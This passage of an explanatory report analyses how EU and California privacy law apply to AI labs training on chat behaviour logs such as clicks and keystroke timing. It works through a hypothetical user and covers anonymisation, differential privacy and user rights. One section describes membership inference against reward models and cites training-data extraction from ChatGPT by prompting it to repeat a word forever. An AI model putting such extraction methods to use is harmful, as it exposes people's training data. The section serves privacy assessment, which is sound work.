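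The simplified approach isn't a separate legal standard, so Nora couldn't use it to prove that a company holds her personal data. She would have to show that a relevant holder could realistically identify her. The law firm Stephenson Harwood considers the simplified approach easier to defend for organisations that handle sensitive information or can't be confident about what recipients can do (*The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). A laboratory with health questions in its chat logs is one such organisation.

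### How quickly records become unique

In a hypothetical dataset, each of a million chat sessions is described by a few features, such as the length of the longest pause or the number of deletions. The features are unrelated, and each has either ten or four equally common values.

| Number of features | Unique sessions, ten values each | Unique sessions, four values each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | Almost none |
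| 6 | 37% | Almost none |
| 7 | 90% | Almost none |
| 8 | 99% | Almost none |
| 10 | 99.99% | 39% |

In a dataset of a million sessions, six features with ten values each produce a million combinations, or one per session on average. Two more features make nearly every session unique. With coarser values, it takes considerably more features to make sessions unique, but it can still happen.

Real features overlap, which makes uniqueness rarer, but their values are also uneven, so an unusual user stands out sooner than the table suggests. According to the Spanish regulator AEPD, a film service released ratings by 500,000 customers in 2006 and described them as anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, found that eight ratings could isolate 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were known only to within two weeks.

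Ratings of chatbot answers are harder to exploit in this way. Thousands of people rate the same film, and some also do so publicly under their own names. Usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so an outsider is less likely to have anything to match the rating against.

### Nora's log at four stages

The next table applies the criteria to Nora's log as the company removes more detail, assuming the company has already deleted the account code and the lookup table that could restore it.

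| What remains | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events, including her words | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Five coarse features | May fail | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| "Second answer better than first" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Average pause of a million users | Passes | Passes | Depends on what else the company releases |

The raw events contain hundreds of keystroke times, a combination that no other session will share. Someone could match the clock times to a network log, or the typing rhythm to another sample of her typing. The words also reveal that she is worried about her health.

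Nora's five features might be her device type, one regeneration, one deletion, a pause of between five and ten seconds, and a medium-length prompt. Even if this combination is unique, it may not link to any other record about her. The EDPB considers the linkage criterion likely to be met when nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it isn't correlated with similar records about the same person. One of its examples is a physiological state that varies over time. A single pause is similar, but Nora's usual typing speed is more stable and would be easier to link to other records.

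The preference label on its own easily passes the test for anonymity, but the record becomes unique once the company attaches the text it needs for training, including Nora's 40 words. If she had posted the same question on a health forum, anyone could link the record to her post.

An average contains no individual records, but anyone who also has the average without Nora may be able to work out her pause by subtraction, as in the earlier example. A count of zero can be just as revealing. If an employer's dashboard shows eight chatbot users in a team of eight and no thumbs up, the manager knows that every member used the chatbot and none of them gave it a thumbs up.

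### Comparing the result with and without one person

Some conclusions about Nora don't come from her data. If a dataset shows that people who ask about Parkinson's often regenerate the answer, someone could guess that she does too. The dataset would support that guess even if she had never used the chatbot. The EDPB doesn't treat this kind of generalisation as a violation of the inference criterion.

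It can be hard to tell where a conclusion came from, especially when a complex model produced it. In such cases, the EDPB suggests making two versions of the data, one from the full original and one from a copy without the person's records. If the inference about Nora works equally well with both, it comes from the population at large, but if it works only with the version that includes her, it comes from her data.

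Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* be a dataset that includes Nora and *D*′ the same dataset without her. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more protection.

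Suppose 41 users, including Nora, deleted a sentence about a relative's illness. Without her, the count would be 40. The company chooses an ε of 0.5 and publishes the count after adding random noise with an average size of 2. Because *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, including Nora makes any given published number at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who was 50% sure she was counted can't become more than 62% sure after seeing the published number, whatever else they know.

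Rounding gives no such guarantee. If 999,999 other users pause for 4.049998 seconds on average, adding Nora's seven-second pause raises the average to 4.050001. The published figure, rounded to one decimal place, changes from 4.0 to 4.1. Anyone who knew the others' average could tell that Nora had paused for longer than that.

The EDPB's comparison is easier to satisfy than differential privacy because it tests one inference about one person, while differential privacy covers every result and everyone in the data. But differential privacy can protect a person less than it appears to if ε applies to each label separately. If each of Nora's 20 labels has an ε of 0.5, her total could reach 10. The limit would then rise from 1.65 to about 22,000, which protects her very little. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore say whether its ε covers a label or a person.

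### The sharing of Google's search data

The closest real test of these ideas concerns search logs. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on dominant online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data, after anonymising the personal data of the people who searched. Providers of AI chatbots with a search function can also apply for the data.

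Google's original method was to release a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). It released figures on a search result only if at least five signed-in users had viewed it in the same country on the same type of device. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, this removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and rivals showed little interest in what was left.

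On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to use a different method. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who helped design it, has explained the steps, which PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* sets out:

- Google removes user identifiers and exact times, so that recipients can't readily join one person's searches together.
- It deletes every record containing a word, name or address that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
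- It deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language.
- It replaces the location with a large region and reduces the device to one of three types. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language.

Google also replaces the exact time a user spent on a result with an interval. These steps would remove Nora's question, because she typed 212 characters and the limit for English is somewhere between 50 and 75. They would probably keep a shorter search such as "shaking hands morning".

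The Commission combines these steps with restrictions on recipients, who must keep the data in a separate environment and delete it after 13 months. They must not link it to other data, try to identify anyone, or use it to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor checks them before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards.

Desfontaines says the technical steps leave some risk, which the contracts reduce. His team considered the remaining risk too high if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's searches, identify the person behind a random record, or identify many people by simple methods. The team rejected differential privacy because its guarantee was largely incompatible with useful data. Noise large enough to hide one person also hides queries that only a few people typed, which are the queries Google's rivals lack most.

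Google says the protection is too weak. According to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*, Google's researchers took the method in the Commission's April draft and identified individual users in the treated data within two hours. Desfontaines replies that Google ignored the contracts, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, and mostly didn't check whether its matches were right. He was the Commission's paid adviser, so his account isn't neutral. Google's findings led to some changes, including larger regions and a higher minimum number of users who must share the same details.

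### Did the EDPB contradict itself?

The EDPB commented on the April draft in a letter to the Commission on 5 May, two months before adopting its own guidelines. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), accepted that contracts could reduce the risk left after Google alters the data, but did not accept that they could replace altering it. Talus stressed that a binding EU act imposes these contracts, and warned that the measures "might not be easily transferrable" to other cases.

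Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB also called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it. The final decision includes the EDPB's requests to delete timestamps and limit device types to three, but the published accounts that Rijo reviewed don't mention noise.

Peter Craddock, a data lawyer in Brussels, called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission". He argues that it avoids an open conflict with the July guidelines over whose data must be anonymised and which measures are sufficient. The EDPB accepts that only the searcher must be anonymous. If Nora searches for her father by name, the record can still contain his personal data, which the GDPR continues to protect. Craddock considers this a questionable reading of the DMA.

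On the second point, *Anonymisation, Two Ways* also finds a tension, because the guidelines treat contracts as part of the context and not as a substitute for changing the data. But the letter also requires Google to change the data, so the two documents are closer on contracts than the paper suggests.

The EDPB's guidelines and Desfontaines's tests are harder to reconcile on rare failures. Under the guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and a re-identification technique can count as successful if it identifies a single person. Desfontaines's tests allow a handful of identifiable records, so a dataset could pass them and still not be anonymous under the guidelines.

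A laboratory that licensed its chat logs to researchers under similar contracts and audits couldn't count on the more lenient treatment. In its letter, the EDPB limited its reasoning to cases where an EU act imposes the contracts, and no EU act would impose the laboratory's.

The arrangement is untested because licensing does not start until January 2027. The search company DuckDuckGo objects that recipients face external audits while nobody outside Google checks Google's figures on what the filters remove (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). According to its press release, the Commission can change the anonymisation measures later, for example after an independent evaluation (European Commission (2026)).

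### When a model is anonymous

Recipients of Google's data must also check that any model they train on it doesn't reproduce identifiable records. A model can memorise parts of its training data, even though it doesn't store the data as a table.

European regulators disagreed about whether trained models are anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models contain no personal data because they store fragments of words and the relationships between them. That December, the European Data Protection Board decided in Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland's regulator, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

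Under the opinion, a model is anonymous if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they mean to. This assessment takes into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence, such as records of how it prepared the data and the results of attacks on its own model. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous.

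The 2026 draft connects this to the inference criterion, which the EDPB says a model can violate if someone prompts it with additional information and learns something new and meaningful about a particular person. Here too, comparing models trained with and without that person's records shows whether the answer came from their data. But a large model would have to be retrained for this, probably several times, because training is partly random and models trained on identical data can differ.

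California's Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, lists formats in which personal information can exist. These include metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

The phrase "capable of outputting" sets no minimum likelihood, so it looks stricter than the EDPB's test. But it describes only a format, and the information must still be reasonably linkable to a consumer or household. The phrase also focuses on outputs. If an attacker could recover Nora's record only by analysing the model's internal numbers, that recovery would clearly count under the EDPB's opinion, but in California the company could argue that the model had not output anything.

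### What a reward model could reveal

A general reward model produces only scores, so it can't reproduce Nora's question, but someone might be able to tell from the scores whether her label was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

Suppose reward models score the second answer higher than the first by an average of 0.4 when trained without Nora's label and 0.9 when trained with it. Randomness in training makes this gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who guesses that her label was included whenever the gap exceeds 0.65 will be right about 69% of the time.

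To try this, the attacker needs Nora's exact prompt and both answers, so they already know about her shaking hands. The attack reveals only which answer she preferred and that her reaction was probably used in training. A general reward model is therefore a fairly poor source of information about her.

A personalised reward model is much riskier because its scores depend on the user. Without knowing anything Nora had written, someone with access to the model could enter her code, compare the scores of answers with and without a paragraph on Parkinson's, and learn that she prefers to avoid the subject. If her preferences are stored in a separate profile, as in the persona-based system, deleting the profile may solve most of the problem. If they are part of the model's parameters, the company would have to retrain or alter the model.

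The chatbot itself can reveal more than either kind of reward model because it produces text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, partly by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

Preference data seems to leave less trace in a chatbot if the company first trains a reward model on it, then uses that model to train the chatbot. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that a coding model was much less likely to memorise examples used for the reward model than examples it learned from directly. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, increased the risk. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) likewise found membership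 inference easier against models trained this way. The difference matters most for edits, because a chatbot trained directly on preferences would learn to imitate Nora's edited answer.

Membership inference against language models has often failed. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that most attacks barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger method that involves training many comparison models. The method worked, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

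These results are encouraging for a laboratory, but they are averages over many training examples, and the EDPB's test protects each person. An attack that usually fails may still work on someone whose prompt was unusual or appeared in the training data many times. The studies also used text and code, not behavioural logs. Hayes and colleagues attacked models with at most a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot has, and larger models tend to memorise more. A company that wants to call its reward model anonymous would have to test attacks on that model.

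### What protection costs in training value

The easiest way to protect response times is to round them. If the company rounds each time to the nearest second, the 218 milliseconds between Nora's "h" and "a" become zero, and little remains of her typing rhythm except her overall speed. The time she takes to choose between two answers is longer, so rounding preserves it much better. In the drift-diffusion example with a value difference of 1 and a threshold of 2, decision times average 1.93 seconds with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Rounding adds so little error that the company needs only about 5% more choices to estimate the average equally well.

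On-device processing goes further, because the browser could reduce Nora's session to "one deletion, regenerated within a minute" and send only that. The company would never hold her keystroke timings, but it also couldn't compute anything else from the session. If it later found that its ten-second rule counted slow readers as dissatisfied, it couldn't apply a better rule to old sessions.

A device can also do some of the training. Google has trained models for its phone keyboard this way, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone trains the model on what its owner types and sends back the changes, and Google limits the combined changes and adds noise to them. The reward model for a leading chatbot, unlike these keyboard models, is usually too large to run on a phone, so on-device processing for chatbots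 is more practical for computing features than for training.

Deleting the raw events once the company has produced its labels has a similar drawback. The company can check the labels while the events are still on the server. Keeping the events for less time leaves less data for a hacker to steal or for the company to sell if it goes bankrupt, but also less time to discover a mistake. Keeping the raw events of a small sample of consenting users would let the company test new rules without keeping everyone's.

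Aggregate statistics lose very little accuracy to privacy noise when the group is large. If the company counts any pause above 60 seconds as 60 and publishes the average under differential privacy with an ε of 0.5, the noise changes the average by about 0.0001 seconds for a million users. For 20 users, it changes the average by about 6 seconds, which is more than the typical pause.

The greater difficulty is that a reward model learns from particular answers, and an average pause doesn't show which answer was better. If a thousand people compare the same two answers, the company can train on the share who preferred each one and discard the individual choices. Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model improved when it used agreement among annotators, a signal of this kind. Ordinary chat rarely provides such a signal, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each person. To get one, the company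 would have to show the same pairs to many users, which makes the feedback less like ordinary use.

A company that needs individual examples can train with differential privacy, which limits how much each example changes the model and adds noise at every step. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got competitive results from preference training with this protection, though they tested it on small models. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy drops most for groups with few examples in the data. A preference shared by five people with an unusual disability may therefore disappear in the noise, though one shared by half of all users will survive.

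## What AI laboratories must do when the signals are personal data

A laboratory that can't make its logs anonymous needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds before it trains on them. For a private company, the realistic options are a contract with the user, the user's consent, and legitimate interests. A contract is the weakest option because the CJEU held in Meta v Bundeskartellamt that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contracted service, and a chatbot can answer users without learning from their reactions.

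### The legitimate-interests test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, set out three conditions that a company must meet. It must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not take precedence over that interest.

The first condition, a legitimate interest, is fairly easy to meet. The EDPB's Guidelines 1/2024, which cover this legal ground in general, require the interest to be lawful, precisely stated, and real at the time of the processing. "Reducing the share of answers that users regenerate" would pass, while "possible future research" probably wouldn't. A commercial interest can count, as the CJEU confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details.

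The second condition is met only if the company could not do as well with less intrusive data. One alternative is the heart reaction, which Meta has used. If a chatbot writes 100 million answers a day and users leave a heart on 0.1% of them, the company gets 100,000 deliberate ratings and would have to explain why it also needs regenerate clicks. It could reasonably answer that people who leave hearts are unusual, and that hearts rarely show what went wrong.

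That answer is much weaker for keystroke timing, because there is no public evidence that it improves chatbots. A company could run a small trial with volunteers to find out whether it does. Until it has some result, I doubt it can show that it needs every user's keystroke timing.

The third condition, usually called the balancing test, depends on how sensitive the data is, what people reasonably expect, and how using the data could affect them. Guidelines 1/2024 warn that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect it. Nora probably expects the company to notice that she regenerated an answer, since she pressed a button to do so. She would be much more surprised to learn that it had timed her pause before "Parkinson's".

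In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and its impact on them. A laboratory that uses only clicks inside its own chatbot, and no data from other websites, has a better case for relying on this interest.

The EDPB's draft suggests safeguards that can tip the balance, including excluding certain kinds of data from collection, replacing identifiers with codes, deleting or anonymising data as soon as possible, making it easier for people to exercise their rights, and limiting what the model can memorise. The draft doesn't cover an organisation's own data, so it applies to product logs only by analogy. For Nora's log, the equivalent would be to filter out conversations about health and to drop the account code once the company has made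 the label.

In June 2025 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, accepted that improving a product or service may be a legitimate interest for AI development. Its suggested safeguards include letting people object in advance without giving a reason, and waiting a reasonable time after telling them about the training before starting it.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court has applied the test to AI training, though on different data. In May 2025 a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused. It accepted Meta's interest as legitimate and saw no equally effective method that was less intrusive. In the balancing test, it weighed in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed direct identifiers such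 as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

Laboratories cite this ruling as support for training without consent, and it does offer some. But the court issued it in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, and its most important reason doesn't apply to Nora's conversation, which was never public. She can't make the conversation more private by changing a setting, and no search engine would have found it.

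The court was also more lenient about sensitive data than a chatbot company should expect. Article 9's exception for information that people have made public arguably covers posts about their own health, but it doesn't cover private chats.

### When consent is necessary

Two rules can require consent whatever the result of the balancing test. The ePrivacy rule on reading a user's device covers keystroke times and unsent text that a script collects for training. Article 9 covers Nora's question about her shaking hands, so the company needs one of that article's exceptions as well as a legitimate interest, and explicit consent is the obvious exception.

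Companies have hoped to avoid this when they collect sensitive data by accident. In GC and Others (2019), the CJEU held that Article 9 applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so the search engine doesn't have to check every page before linking to it. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a company scrapes incidentally, if the company takes measures to prevent collecting and spreading it.

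I don't think a chatbot company can rely on this. The company knows that many people ask about their health, and it receives those questions directly from them. It could filter such conversations out of the training data, which a search engine can't do with the whole web.

Consent has to be a real choice. If Nora could use the chatbot only by agreeing to let the company record her typing, her consent probably wouldn't be valid, because the chatbot works without the recording. She must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Even if only 5% of a million users agreed, a laboratory would have 50,000 typists, far more than any of the response-time studies had, though they might not be typical.

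Large-scale use of health data also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before the processing begins. A laboratory that plans to record all its users' typing should do one even if it intends to filter out health questions.

### Reusing logs collected for something else

Companies collect most product logs for purposes such as fixing faults or blocking bots. The GDPR allows a company to reuse this data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what to consider: the link between the purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards.

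In Digi v NAIH (2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. It kept the database for about 18 months after it should have deleted it, and a hacker gained access. The CJEU held that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose because they had a concrete link to providing the service, but that keeping the database longer than the tests required broke the separate rule on storage.

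| Original purpose | New purpose | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a second answer when Nora clicks regenerate | Training a general reward model on the click | Arguable, with safeguards |
| Finding out why the text box freezes | Testing a repair | Yes |
| Finding out why the text box freezes | Training on pauses | Probably not |
| Blocking bots | Building a profile of how decisively each user types | No |

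The table is my reading of the factors, which no court has applied to chatbot logs. The third row fails mainly because, once the engineer knows the text box was working, the pause has nothing to do with a frozen box.

The company cannot rely on the compatibility test if it originally needed consent to collect the data. The EDPB took this position in its guidelines on connected cars, which also send data back from a user's device. If Nora agreed to keystroke capture for one purpose, the company has to ask her again before using the data for another.

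### The proposed AI article

The European Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus would add Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would recognise processing as a possible legitimate interest when it is "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating AI, as quoted by the analytics vendor SealMetrics. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, a company would still have to show that the processing is necessary, pass a balancing test, minimise the data, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object.

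The Council, which represents the member states, first rejected the idea and then revived it. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council explicitly opposed the new article. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, had supported the article on condition that it included safeguards, Agence Europe noted. A draft of 21 May brought back language on legitimate interests, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. But the language was only in the preamble, and Truth on the Market pointed out that the draft no longer included the unconditional right to object.

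Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. Its draft, leaked in September, put the clause back into the main text as Article 88bis, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) complained that the draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on minimisation, transparency and objection.

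Governments were divided. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the GDPR singling out one technology, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Some countries had pressed for a right to object, and the October draft included a reference to the GDPR's existing right.

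The Council adopted its position on 21 October, in document ST 14756/26. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object would apply whichever legal ground a company used. Germany was among the countries that voted against the package, but its main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets.

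The privacy group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its founder, Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights, even for data those people entered decades ago. The group also says that the Council's two safeguards add nothing, because the existing right to object and the duty to take technical measures would apply anyway.

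noyb is right about the safeguards. Its claim that AI processing would become lawful automatically is harder to accept, because Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test and KIberblick reads the Council's text as keeping it. ETUCE makes a more careful version of the objection, which is that naming AI in the law creates a presumption that such processing has great value to society. A regulator weighing Nora's pause against a laboratory's interests would then start from a point slightly closer to the laboratory.

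The argument for the article is that the law is currently uncertain. Truth on the Market considers the article necessary to settle questions that the EDPB deliberately left open in its 2024 opinion on AI models. Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. The other, Marina Kaljurand, has said she will accept no compromises on data protection, according to Ströbele Romero. Among people who would apply the rule, 64% of 114 compliance professionals in financial services opposed it in a survey by an Irish professional body, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*.

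The article would change less for behavioural logs than either side suggests. It would settle the first condition, which laboratories can already meet, but they would still have to show that they need the data and that users' interests don't override their own. The right to object matters more. Under the Commission's text, Nora could object without giving a reason, while under the Council's she would have to explain why her situation justifies the objection.

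The package also contains an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets by accident. The Council's version covers only incidental traces, which the company must delete if it finds them. According to Truth on the Market, the May draft expressly excluded data collected through prompts. If the final text keeps that exclusion, the exception won't cover Nora's question.

None of this is law yet, and Parliament's two negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

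### What the notice must say

When a company collects personal data from users, including by observing them, Article 13 of the GDPR doesn't require it to list the categories of data, although Article 14 does require this for data obtained from someone else. On a literal reading, a chatbot company could record typing rhythm and explain its purposes to users without mentioning typing rhythm.

Regulators don't accept that reading. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, it held that users must be able to see which categories of data a company uses for which purpose and on which legal ground. The fine isn't final, because the CJEU confirmed in February 2026 that WhatsApp can challenge the EDPB's binding decision in the case, according to Truth on the Market. But the general duty of transparency supports the same requirement, because people can't object to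 a recording they don't know about.

A company that records keystroke timing should name it in its privacy notice. A phrase like "how you interact with our Services" is too vague. The regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor wording, since it doesn't explain what the services are or how the data will help. An adequate notice could be short: "We record when you press keys, but not which keys, and use the timings to train our models if you agree."

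The notice must also cover recipients. After EDPS v SRB, these include a university that receives only coded logs. Under Article 13, the company's notice can name either the recipients or categories of recipients, such as "academic researchers".

A user who later makes an access request can find out who received their data. In RW v Österreichische Post (2023), the CJEU held that the company must give the recipients' actual identity unless it can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If Nora asks, the company has to name the university.

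### Nora's rights over her log

The company normally has a month to answer an access request from Nora. The CJEU said in a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency that the copy of her data must be faithful and intelligible. For her session, the copy must include the events on her account, the 400 or so keystroke times if the company kept them, and any conclusion it stored about her, such as "hesitant". A file of unexplained numbers wouldn't be intelligible, so the company should explain what each column means.

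If the company deletes raw events after 30 days and Nora asks for her data on day 31, it can give her only what it derived from those events. The company can probably find her preference label in a training set if the label still carries her session code or her text. Otherwise, it can answer that it no longer knows which label is hers.

**Objection.** When a company relies on legitimate interests, Nora can object on grounds relating to her particular situation, such as that her log reveals a worry about a serious illness. The company must then stop using her data unless it shows compelling reasons that override her interests. It is hard to imagine a compelling reason to keep one person's clicks in a training set of millions, since the model would be just as good without them. The same argument would defeat nearly every refusal, so laboratories have good reason to offer an unconditional opt-out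 and avoid handling objections one by one.

If the company relies on consent instead, she simply withdraws it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

**Erasure.** If Nora's objection succeeds, she has the right to have the data deleted. The company can easily delete the events and the label, and it must tell the university to do the same unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is less clear what the company should do about a reward model already trained on her click.

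An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase. If the model isn't anonymous, the CNIL's guidance is that the company should consider retraining it, but where that would be disproportionate, filtering the model's outputs may be enough. A laboratory that builds a new reward model from scratch every month can leave Nora's label out of the next one. If it instead keeps adjusting the same model, as Cursor does every few hours, her label will have shaped every later version.

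The company is in a worse position if it had no legal ground for processing the data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a regulator can order it to erase the training data or even the model. The opinion also says that if the company makes the model anonymous before using it, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the lawfulness of that use. A general reward model has a reasonable chance of meeting that condition, unlike one that stores each user's preferences.

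### Duties in California

California doesn't require a legal ground, so a company may collect Nora's typing rhythm without asking, as long as it tells her at or before collection. The notice must list the categories of personal information, the purposes, how long the company keeps each category, and whether it sells or shares any of them. Because the notice only has to list categories, the law doesn't clearly require the word "keystroke" when the company isn't identifying anyone. The company could describe the timings as internet activity, although the state's regulations require the description to give people a meaningful understanding of what is collected.

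The regulations also contain a test similar to Europe's compatibility test. A company's use of data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that consumers would reasonably expect, or to another compatible purpose. Otherwise the company needs consent. In 2025 the attorney general relied on the statute's purpose limit against Healthline, a health website that had shared article titles that suggested a reader's illness. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. Training on a debugging log would raise the same issue, though with much less obvious harm.

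Nora can opt out of the sale of her information and of its sharing for targeted advertising. Neither opt-out applies when a laboratory uses the information to train its own model. Giving the logs to another company for money or something else of value would normally be a sale, unless that company is a vendor working under the required contract.

Her other rights are narrower than they seem. Her right to limit the use of sensitive information has wide exceptions. Her right to deletion covers information the company collected "from" her, which is narrower wording than in the right to know. The company might therefore be able to delete the record of a pause but keep an inference it drew from that pause, such as "hesitant".

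Since 1 January 2026, companies have also had to assess the risks of certain activities before starting them. For activities that were already under way, they have until the end of 2027. Several of the triggers could apply to behavioural logs:

| What the company does with Nora's session | Risk assessment? |
|---|---|
| Trains a general reward model on regenerate clicks | Not for that reason alone |
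| Analyses her health question and trains on it | Yes, as sensitive information |
| Trains a system to recognise users by their typing | Yes, as identity verification |
| Trains a system to detect frustration from typing speed | Probably, as emotion recognition |
| Sells the log | Yes |

The assessment must weigh the activity's benefits against the risks to consumers' privacy. A laboratory that has already written a European impact assessment can reuse much of it.

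### What the training opt-outs cover

All four large companies have offered some way to refuse training. The table gives the position as they described it in 2025.

| Company | What the user can refuse | Does a thumbs up or down override it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on new conversations | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Training on new or resumed chats and coding sessions | Yes, for the related conversation |
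| Google | Saving Gemini activity, and with it training on future chats | Yes, if the user submits feedback |
| Meta | In Europe, training on public posts and on chats with its AI, through an objection form | Not stated |

These controls refer to conversations, content or activity, but none mentions the time between keystrokes, deletions in a draft, or the number of regenerated answers. Google's setting comes closest to covering behaviour because it governs all stored activity. With the others, a company could stop using Nora's words and still count her click as a vote against the first answer, without contradicting what it told her. I have seen no evidence that any of these companies does this. A click is of little use without the text of the answer, so a company that honours the opt-out for text also gives up most of the value of the behavioural data.

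The exception for ratings is more likely to surprise people. Suppose Nora switches training off, asks about her shaking hands, and gives the second answer a thumbs up. She may think she is only telling the company that the answer was good. At OpenAI and Anthropic, she has also made her question available for training. Both companies disclose this, but a notice next to the button would be much fairer than a sentence on a help page.

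The legal right to object covers any processing based on legitimate interests, including training on clicks, even if a laboratory's opt-out switch covers less. The laboratory could close this gap by making the switch cover everything it learns from a session.

### Enforcement against chatbot companies

Italy has been the most active country. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. Among other conditions for lifting the order, the Garante required OpenAI to use consent or legitimate interests, instead of a contract, as its legal ground for training and to give people a way to object.

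In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had breached its duty of transparency, had not reported a data breach, and had no proper age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The 2023 conditions changed how OpenAI operates, but nobody can now cite the fine as authority on what training requires.

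The Garante fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, again over its legal basis for processing data, its privacy policy and the lack of age checks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected that summer, and the Commission opened a wider inquiry in April 2025.

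These cases concern text that people wrote, children's access, or notices that explained too little. None was about clicks, edits or typing rhythm, probably because regulators can read a privacy policy but can't see an event log. The absence of such cases therefore offers a laboratory only limited comfort. The failings regulators have punished, a missing legal ground and a vague notice, are the ones a laboratory is most likely to repeat with behavioural data. The maximum GDPR fine for either is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

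### Duties by signal

In this table, "settled" means a statute or a CJEU ruling gives a clear answer. "Judgement" means the answer depends on guidance, analogy or the facts. The European entries assume the company relies on the GDPR as it stands in December 2026.

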